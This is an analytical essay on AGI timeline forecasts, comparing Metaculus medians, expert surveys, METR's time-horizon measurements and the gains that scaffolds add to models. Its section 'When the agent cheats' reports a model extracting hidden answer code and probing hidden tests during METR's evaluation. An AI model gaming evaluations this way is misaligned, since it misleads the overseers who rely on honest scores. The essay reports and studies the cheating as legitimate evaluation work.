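The model car is the main difference between the strong question and the rest. To assemble it, a robot must pick up small parts, fit them together and notice mistakes, and success at exams is little evidence that a system can do this. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, says robotics is lagging, so an AI might do remote jobs or help with scientific research before it can meet this definition. It also thinks the definition is too easy in another respect, because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or have a new scientific idea. A system could meet all four criteria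 and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Both criticisms seem right, and together they affect what the interval means. If the remaining digital criteria fall soon, the time between the weak and strong dates will mostly be the time it takes robots to become good with their hands. For someone using Legg's scheme, in which even full AGI is purely cognitive, that is the wrong interval. (A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI. So few people traded on it that the number is more of a curiosity than evidence.)

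### How the two medians have moved

The oldest pair of dates is rounded and comes from a March 2023 forum post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The other pairs come from copies of Metaculus pages. Where Metaculus gives only a month for the later date, the gap is counted to the first of that month.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Gap in years |
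|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | About 8 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 4.8 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

The gap between the weak and strong dates has shrunk by more than half since 2023. For most of that period, it shrank mainly because the weak date moved later, not because forecasters grew more confident in a fast transition. Between March 2023 and Metaculus's figures of February 2025, the weak date moved more than two years later while the strong date barely changed. A later weak date also accounted for more than half of the smaller narrowing between October 2025 and July 2026. Only the latest change is consistent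 with growing confidence in a fast transition. Between July and October 2026, the weak date moved almost a year earlier and the strong date almost two.

The forecast for the weak date has also kept slipping. The median was about two years off in March 2023, in October 2025 and again in Metaculus's figures of June 2026. This is probably because forecasters gradually realised how awkward the criteria were, and that nobody was in a hurry to test a system against them. Disappointing AI progress is a less likely explanation, since Todd finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over the last 18 months of this period.

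The forecast date for strong AGI has been steadier. A Longterm Wiki summary of a post from the time of GPT-4o puts it around mid-2030, a few months earlier than the October 2026 figure. The forecast for "general AI" has therefore moved out to 2033 and then returned close to its earlier date.

The distributions around these medians are wide. In October 2026 the middle half of the distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a range of more than eight years, while the gap between the two medians was only 3.2 years. For weakly general AI, the middle half ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. The first date had already passed, so forecasters gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public. A past date is possible because the official date is the day someone publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judges accept it much later.

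### Why 3.2 years is not the median interval

The gap between two median dates is not the median interval, and uneven progress in robotics could drive them far apart. Suppose that these three futures are equally likely:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots improve alongside language models | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Robots lag behind | 2029 | 2035 | 6 years |
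| Everything is slow, then a breakthrough fixes both | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates for weak and strong AGI are four years apart, but the median interval between them is one year. The four-year figure is the gap between the weak AGI date in one possible future and the strong AGI date in another.

The gap between the median dates can also understate the typical interval. If the pairs are 2027 and 2033, 2030 and 2031, and 2031 and 2037, the median dates are 2030 and 2033, only three years apart. The intervals are six years, one year and six years, so the median interval is six. The 3.2-year gap on Metaculus is therefore compatible with a much shorter or much longer typical interval. Metaculus could find out which by asking people about the interval directly.

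### Questions about the interval itself

Metaculus does have two questions of that kind, but both are about the time until superintelligence, not general AI. Metaculus opened one in 2020 on how many months will separate the first weak AGI from the first "superintelligent oracle", an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. In the other, a user called casens (2021) asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligent AI.

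On 28 October 2025 the median for the oracle was 22.4 months. Two days later the median for superintelligent AI was 32.8 months, and the weak and strong medians were 5.6 years apart. Adding 22.4 months to that week's weak median gives an oracle in about August 2029, nearly four years before the June 2033 median for "general AI". Oddly, the community seemed to expect a machine far cleverer than any human well before one as good as some humans at exams, programming, conversation and building a toy car.

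The model car requirement explains part of this, because an oracle doesn't need physical abilities and could be built without solving robotics. But a superintelligent oracle should be extremely useful to robotics engineers, so a forecaster who holds both views also has to believe that the physical work would take several more years even with its help. That is possible, since somebody has to manufacture the robots and collect data from them, but four years is a long time to get a robot to assemble one model kit.

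The questions also have different forecasters. About 240 people had answered the oracle question, compared with about 1,800 for the strong one. People who forecast the arrival of a superintelligent oracle may be more inclined than average to expect progress to accelerate suddenly. August 2029 is only a rough guide, because adding a median interval to a median date has the same problem as subtracting one median date from another.

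The oracle forecast is also very uncertain. An earlier copy of Metaculus's page had a median of 19.1 months, but a quarter of the probability lay beyond 97.8 months (about eight years), and 14.6% lay beyond 30 years. By October 2025 the median had risen by only three months, but the upper quartile had risen to 159 months, more than 13 years. Many forecasters evidently expect either a very quick jump or a very long wait, which a median of two years doesn't show.

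A year later, in October 2026, the median time to superintelligent AI was 28.1 months, while the gap between the weak and strong dates was about 38 months. The forecasts still put superintelligence before the strong date, but by less than a year instead of almost three.

### What the expert surveys add

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. It also cites a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting political events, that used the same definition as the strong question. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is badly out of date, but it shows that different groups can give very different dates for the same criteria.

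Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Its performance is compared with that of people in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better AI assistants. The forecast event occurs when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

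The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. For one person with exactly the experts' views, the unconditional median would be in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%).

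A few weeks after the survey closed, Metaculus's forecast for general AI was February 2033, about 17 years earlier than the experts' conditional median. The institute's milestone is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require a robot, but its "every occupation" condition is very hard to meet, since one profession that is difficult to automate is enough to delay the whole milestone. By this standard, a system that meets the criteria of Metaculus's strong question could easily be another proto-AGI. Measuring from Metaculus's general AI to the institute's AGI would therefore give an interval of well over a decade, even though both thresholds have the same name.

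An even larger gap appears in a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them. Some of the questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to outperform people at every task. Others were about "full automation of labor", which requires every occupation to be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the combined forecasts:

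| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two medians are 69 years apart, down from 104 years in 2022. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The gap therefore shouldn't be read as an interval between two stages of AI. Slow adoption can't explain it, because AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. In its blog post on the results, AI Impacts says the two questions got very different answers "as always".

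One possible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of a list of exercises on a computer, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, nannies and plumbers. If so, the wording alone can move a median forecast by more than the interval that most two-stage forecasters are trying to estimate.

The statistical method also leaves some room for doubt. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to the task question for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If the occupation question used similar horizons, many respondents considered no year after 2063, so a median of 2116 depends heavily on how the fitted curves behave long after that. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts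 of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment, and proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations. That is reasonable for someone who wants one date for human-level AI, but it removes any gap between the task and occupation forecasts.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd reports that the median researcher in that survey did not expect AI to solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. But AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

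Todd also compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. This is a good reason to move the surveys' dates earlier, though it isn't clear by how much. The biggest misses were on maths and programming benchmarks, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in terms of doing whole jobs at an affordable price, and a benchmark score is weak evidence of that unless someone has compared the AI with people doing the same work.

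## How agents are compared with people on the same tasks

One way to compare an AI system with people is to limit how long the people have. In Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), a "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. The limit applies only to the experts, and the AI may take as long as it needs. Ngo's examples get much harder as t grows:

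| Time t | Tasks on which a t-AGI must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in pictures, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making scientific discoveries |
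| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat eight billion people working together for a year.

This scale suits a two-stage forecast. A forecaster could call a 1-hour AGI proto-AGI and a 1-year AGI full AGI, and the interval would be the time t takes to grow from an hour to a year. The stages couldn't arrive in the wrong order, as Metaculus's could, because a system that beats experts given a year should also beat those experts given an hour.

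A commenter on Ngo's post objected that what an expert does in one second can draw on years of earlier work. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory instantly, using intuitions built over his career. The commenter had spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a laser sensor) would behave, and could then answer questions about it instantly, including new ones. Ngo replied that the month of learning is itself the task, so designing the lidar is a test for a 1-month AGI, and that it would be unfair to quiz an AI on whatever one expert happens to have studied. That seems right for the lidar, but it doesn't settle how much the expert may know before timing begins, which heavily affects measured results.

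### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has turned a similar idea into a measurement for software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with the idea of comparing AI with people by task length. They define an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The method has four steps:

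1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score. The original suite had 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so two people who take one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.
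3. An agent attempts each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail, and where the score is continuous it sets the pass mark at a human level.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve has the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task in human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

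A horizon measured this way covers a much narrower range of tasks than t-AGI does. Kwa and colleagues point out that a one-month horizon on their tasks would not make a system a 1-month AGI, because the tasks involve only software and research. The required success rate also differs, since an agent can have a one-month horizon while failing half of one-month tasks.

### Worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

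On the original suite, METR (2026) measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 4 to 1 for a 27-minute task and 1 to 1 for a 289-minute task, which is 10.7 times as long, or 3.42 doublings. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore falls from 1.386 to 0 over 3.42 doublings, or about 0.41 per doubling. This means the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

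An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The odds are e^(−0.41 × 0.73), or about 0.74 to 1, which is a 43% chance of success. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is very shallow. An agent with a five-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 50% on five-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks, so the horizon is not a sharp limit, though it is easy to misread as one. If the curve held for very short tasks, the same agent's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort it.

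The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

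The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrects the common belief that the horizon is how long an AI can work independently.

### The readings of 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also changed its evaluation software, which had a fairly small effect.

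METR later found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% one. METR (2026) reports in a note on its modelling assumptions that the correction of 3 March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the worked example predate the correction, so the true slope is probably a little steeper than 0.41.

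After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note describes several reasonable choices that would change this figure. The strangest concerns very easy tasks. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes with a success. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the occasional silly failure on an easy task, the curve could be much steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. (The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.)

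*how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about METR's 2025 measurements. The best models then had horizons of one to four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. METR later compared results with and without its public tasks and found little difference for most models. But Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, mainly because the model did so well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. The comparison shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a result, but not that anyone gamed the suite. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

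The suite was also running out of hard tasks. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### When the agent cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three different horizons for the same model. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and the horizon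 depends on how it scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a problem. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval becomes more than five years of full-time work. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is probably the best of the three for someone who wants to use the agent, since they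 wouldn't pay a contractor who cheated either, but it may understate what the model can do.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may account for some of the cheating.

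METR has since moved towards other kinds of task. In September 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

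### What would make the comparison fair

METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools, but it still has to choose which tools to allow. If people may use AI assistants, they finish the tasks faster, so the agent's measured time horizon shrinks.

Agents and people are compared less equally on time and cost. METR limits an agent's running time and token use, but the horizon doesn't include the price of the run. An agent that completes an eight-hour task for a few dollars has the same horizon as one that needs thousands. This omission is serious for forecasts about jobs, for which a cost limit like the Forecasting Research Institute's is a better guide.

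Which people agents should be compared with depends on the question. Ngo wants experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so being "better than most humans at coding" means very little. Legg can use typical people for minimal AGI because his tasks are ones people can typically do. The professionals who attempt METR's tasks have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* nevertheless criticises them as a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This criticism is strongest for the long tasks, since 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have no measured human time. Even measured times are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labelled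 lengths.

Skilled people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, barely more than half, on the two original sets of longer tasks. METR uses only the successful attempts to set task lengths, so an agent's 50% success rate looks worse than it would if it were compared with the human success rate.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a blog post, compares agents with people by finding the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below people's. On METR's data, Claude had roughly caught up with the people, so the post calculates a horizon of more than 800,000 years. But METR has acknowledged that its contractors did not have very strong incentives. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. This change in the human baseline has much less effect on the estimated date at which AI reaches human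 level, which moves only from early 2026 to late 2026 because agents are improving so fast.

Familiarity with a project also greatly affects how long people take. On a small set of real tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for the whole suite, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. METR recommends treating the human in its comparison as a new hire or a freelancer. This is a fair comparison because the agent also starts with no knowledge of the project, but an employer deciding whether to replace a programmer who already knows the code needs the shorter estimate.

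The choice of human baseline can change how fast progress appears to be. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this set, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators seem to have underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest problems. This makes the weaker models look less capable than they were, so later progress looks faster.

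Even with a perfect human baseline, the comparison would be limited because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

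In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence is valuable because the work is real, but the tasks aren't fixed. Staff may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

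### Research judged by the people who had done it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differs from what it was built for. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper without seeing the original. The original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

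The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and web access. They did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and produced complete papers. People helped only by fixing a bug in the scaffold, handling some logistics, granting an extra day (included in the six) and asking the agents to rewrite the papers more clearly. The agents' progress surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who gave a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

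The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

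A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts across 15 rounds of revision. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the research. However, it isn't clear that the AI reviewer could recognise good work, because it never saw a good paper.

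The study does not compare agents and people on equal terms. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and no human team had to answer them in six days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. However, lack of time does not convincingly explain the agents' failures, because both agents used less than half of their budget for model use and finished with hours to spare. The reviewers were confident in their scores, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had nearly all the same failures.

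The models in the study are no longer the strongest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. But METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents may be able to make some discoveries as well as do engineering. Ngo lists making discoveries under a 1-month AGI, and in September 2026 an AI seems to have solved a famous open problem in maths, where a proof can be checked. The agents in the Kirgis study, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to abandon a bad approach. When tests are scored automatically, their designers have largely made those decisions in advance, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence that an agent can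 run a research project.

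## What a scaffold adds to a model

METR's time horizons and the grades for the AI-written research papers all describe a model in a particular scaffold. A higher score may come from a better model, a better scaffold or both. Forecasters need to know which, because training a new model is far more expensive than writing a new scaffold. The computing for GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million, while anyone with access to GPT-4 could write a scaffold for it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the gains people had made by improving models after their initial training. The models it discusses, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, are now old, but scaffolds still have much the same parts.

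### The parts of a scaffold and how they fail

A question alone often leaves open what kind of answer the user wants. Instructions and worked examples narrow this down. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version with no examples. The examples lengthen the prompt, which made each answer roughly 5 to 50 times as expensive in the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the size of the model, and the smaller models didn't benefit much.

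Early models did badly at problems with several steps when they had to output the answer straight away. Instructing a model to reason step by step helps because the model writes out each intermediate result, which can then influence the tokens that follow. This makes the output up to ten times as long, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Tools let a model do things that text prediction does badly or can't do at all, such as exact arithmetic, looking up recent news or changing a file. Toolformer, a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, had a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. Teaching it to call them took only about 0.1% of the original training compute, and it beat the largest GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. It was no better at translation, though, despite having a translator. Tools also can't make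 up for an inability to plan. In a 2023 evaluation, four agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

Because a model keeps nothing between calls, the scaffold also has to store notes and put the relevant ones into later prompts. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, saves its programs in a library so that later programs can use them. After each attempt, the agent Reflexion prompts the model to say how it could have done better, and includes the answer in the next prompt. RETRO, a system that retrieves similar passages while it predicts text, adds less than 10% to the computation needed to run the model. But retrieval helps only if the store contains something relevant and the search finds it. Davidson and colleagues report that RETRO made a model far better at predicting one collection of text but hardly better on two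 others. A wrong note can keep causing errors, since the scaffold may put it into every later prompt.

Long jobs produce more text than the context window can hold. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary. In a 2023 simulation of characters living together and talking to each other, a model rated the importance of each character's memories and periodically summarised them, which helped the characters behave consistently over several days. Each summary takes an extra call to the model, but the more serious problem is lost detail, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. For example, a coding agent might learn early on that a database must stay online. If the summary records only that the agent inspected the database, the agent may later restart it.

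Breaking a goal into parts helps limit the build-up of errors. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right has only a 12% chance of getting 20 steps right. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. A better model could make up this difference, but so could a scaffold that checks each step and allows one retry. Two independent attempts at 90% both fail only 1% of the time, so each step becomes 99% reliable. In practice the gain is smaller, because checks miss errors and a model that gets a step wrong often gets it wrong again in the same way.

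Parsel, a scaffold for programming, has a model describe the functions a program needs and the tests each must pass. It then generates several versions of each function and searches for a combination that works. On APPS, the programming benchmark in Metaculus's strong question, Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems, while two earlier systems solved no more than 14.5%. This approach depends on dividing the work well, because the program can fail even when every part passes its own test if the plan left something out.

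### Many attempts and many agents

A model's output varies from run to run, so a scaffold can collect many attempts and submit the best. Davidson and colleagues describe a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that produced 100 solutions to each maths problem, with a second model choosing among them. This setup took about 200 times the usual computation to run, but it beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had extra training on the problems and no second model. Tree of Thoughts applies the same idea to single steps by having the model propose several next steps, rate them and explore the most promising. LATS, an agent that combines this kind of search with test results and notes on past failures, used about 80 times as much computation as a direct answer on one set of programming problems.

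The value of extra attempts depends heavily on the checker. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right. With a perfect checker, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4% chance of a correct answer. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer in 20, the scaffold will almost certainly accept something, but the first answer it accepts has only a 51% chance of being right. Without a checker, the scaffold can submit the most common answer, but this fails whenever the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

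A single agent has one context window and works on one thing at a time. A scaffold can get around this by running several copies of a model, each with its own prompt and job, and passing messages between them. In the simulation with the summarised memories, the researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the characters passed on invitations, asked each other out and arrived together at the right time.

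Each copy of the model adds to the cost, and each message, like a summary, can leave out something important. Adding a critic doesn't guarantee better work, as Kirgis and colleagues found with their AI reviewer.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a trivia quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted both into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the enhancement does. The method has four steps:

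1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases is a second model that checks maths solutions. Its developers could train it on whether each final answer was right, or pay people to mark every step of the reasoning. Marking every step raised the overall score by about 8 points, from 52% to 60%. Without those marks, a larger system with about 200 times the training compute scored 72%, so multiplying compute by 200 was worth 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points, two-fifths of 20, require

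C′/C = 200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 8. But a straight line fits any two points, so these data can't show whether the real curve is straight. The result also depends on how much extra training helps. If the larger system had scored only 62%, the same 8-percentage-point improvement would have given a gain of 200^0.8, or about 69. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good, or just that more training does little to raise scores on that test. One estimate, for a maths model that also used voting to choose its answers, was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of the figures from this method were implausibly high.

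Where they could, they avoided fitting a curve. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large one without it, the ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. These are some of their results:

| Enhancement | Where it was tested | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
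| Toolformer's five tools | Facts, maths and dates | More than 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Retrieval with RETRO | The text collection where it helped most | More than 43 | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Worked examples | SuperGLUE | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Several reasoning tests | More than 9 | None | 10 |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Maths problems | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
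| LATS | Programming problems | More than 10 | None | About 80 |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain of more than 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But these are favourable cases, since researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. The figure for step-by-step reasoning also comes from a family of models whose largest member had too little training for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and so inflates the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that estimate with other models and mostly less mathematical tests, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests and a meaningless result on the eighth.

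The measure works badly for agents in particular. A model with no scaffold can't open a file, however much training it has had, so there is no C′ at which it matches an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues could give a figure for LATS only because the programming problems it was tested on are short enough for a model to answer directly. On these problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt.

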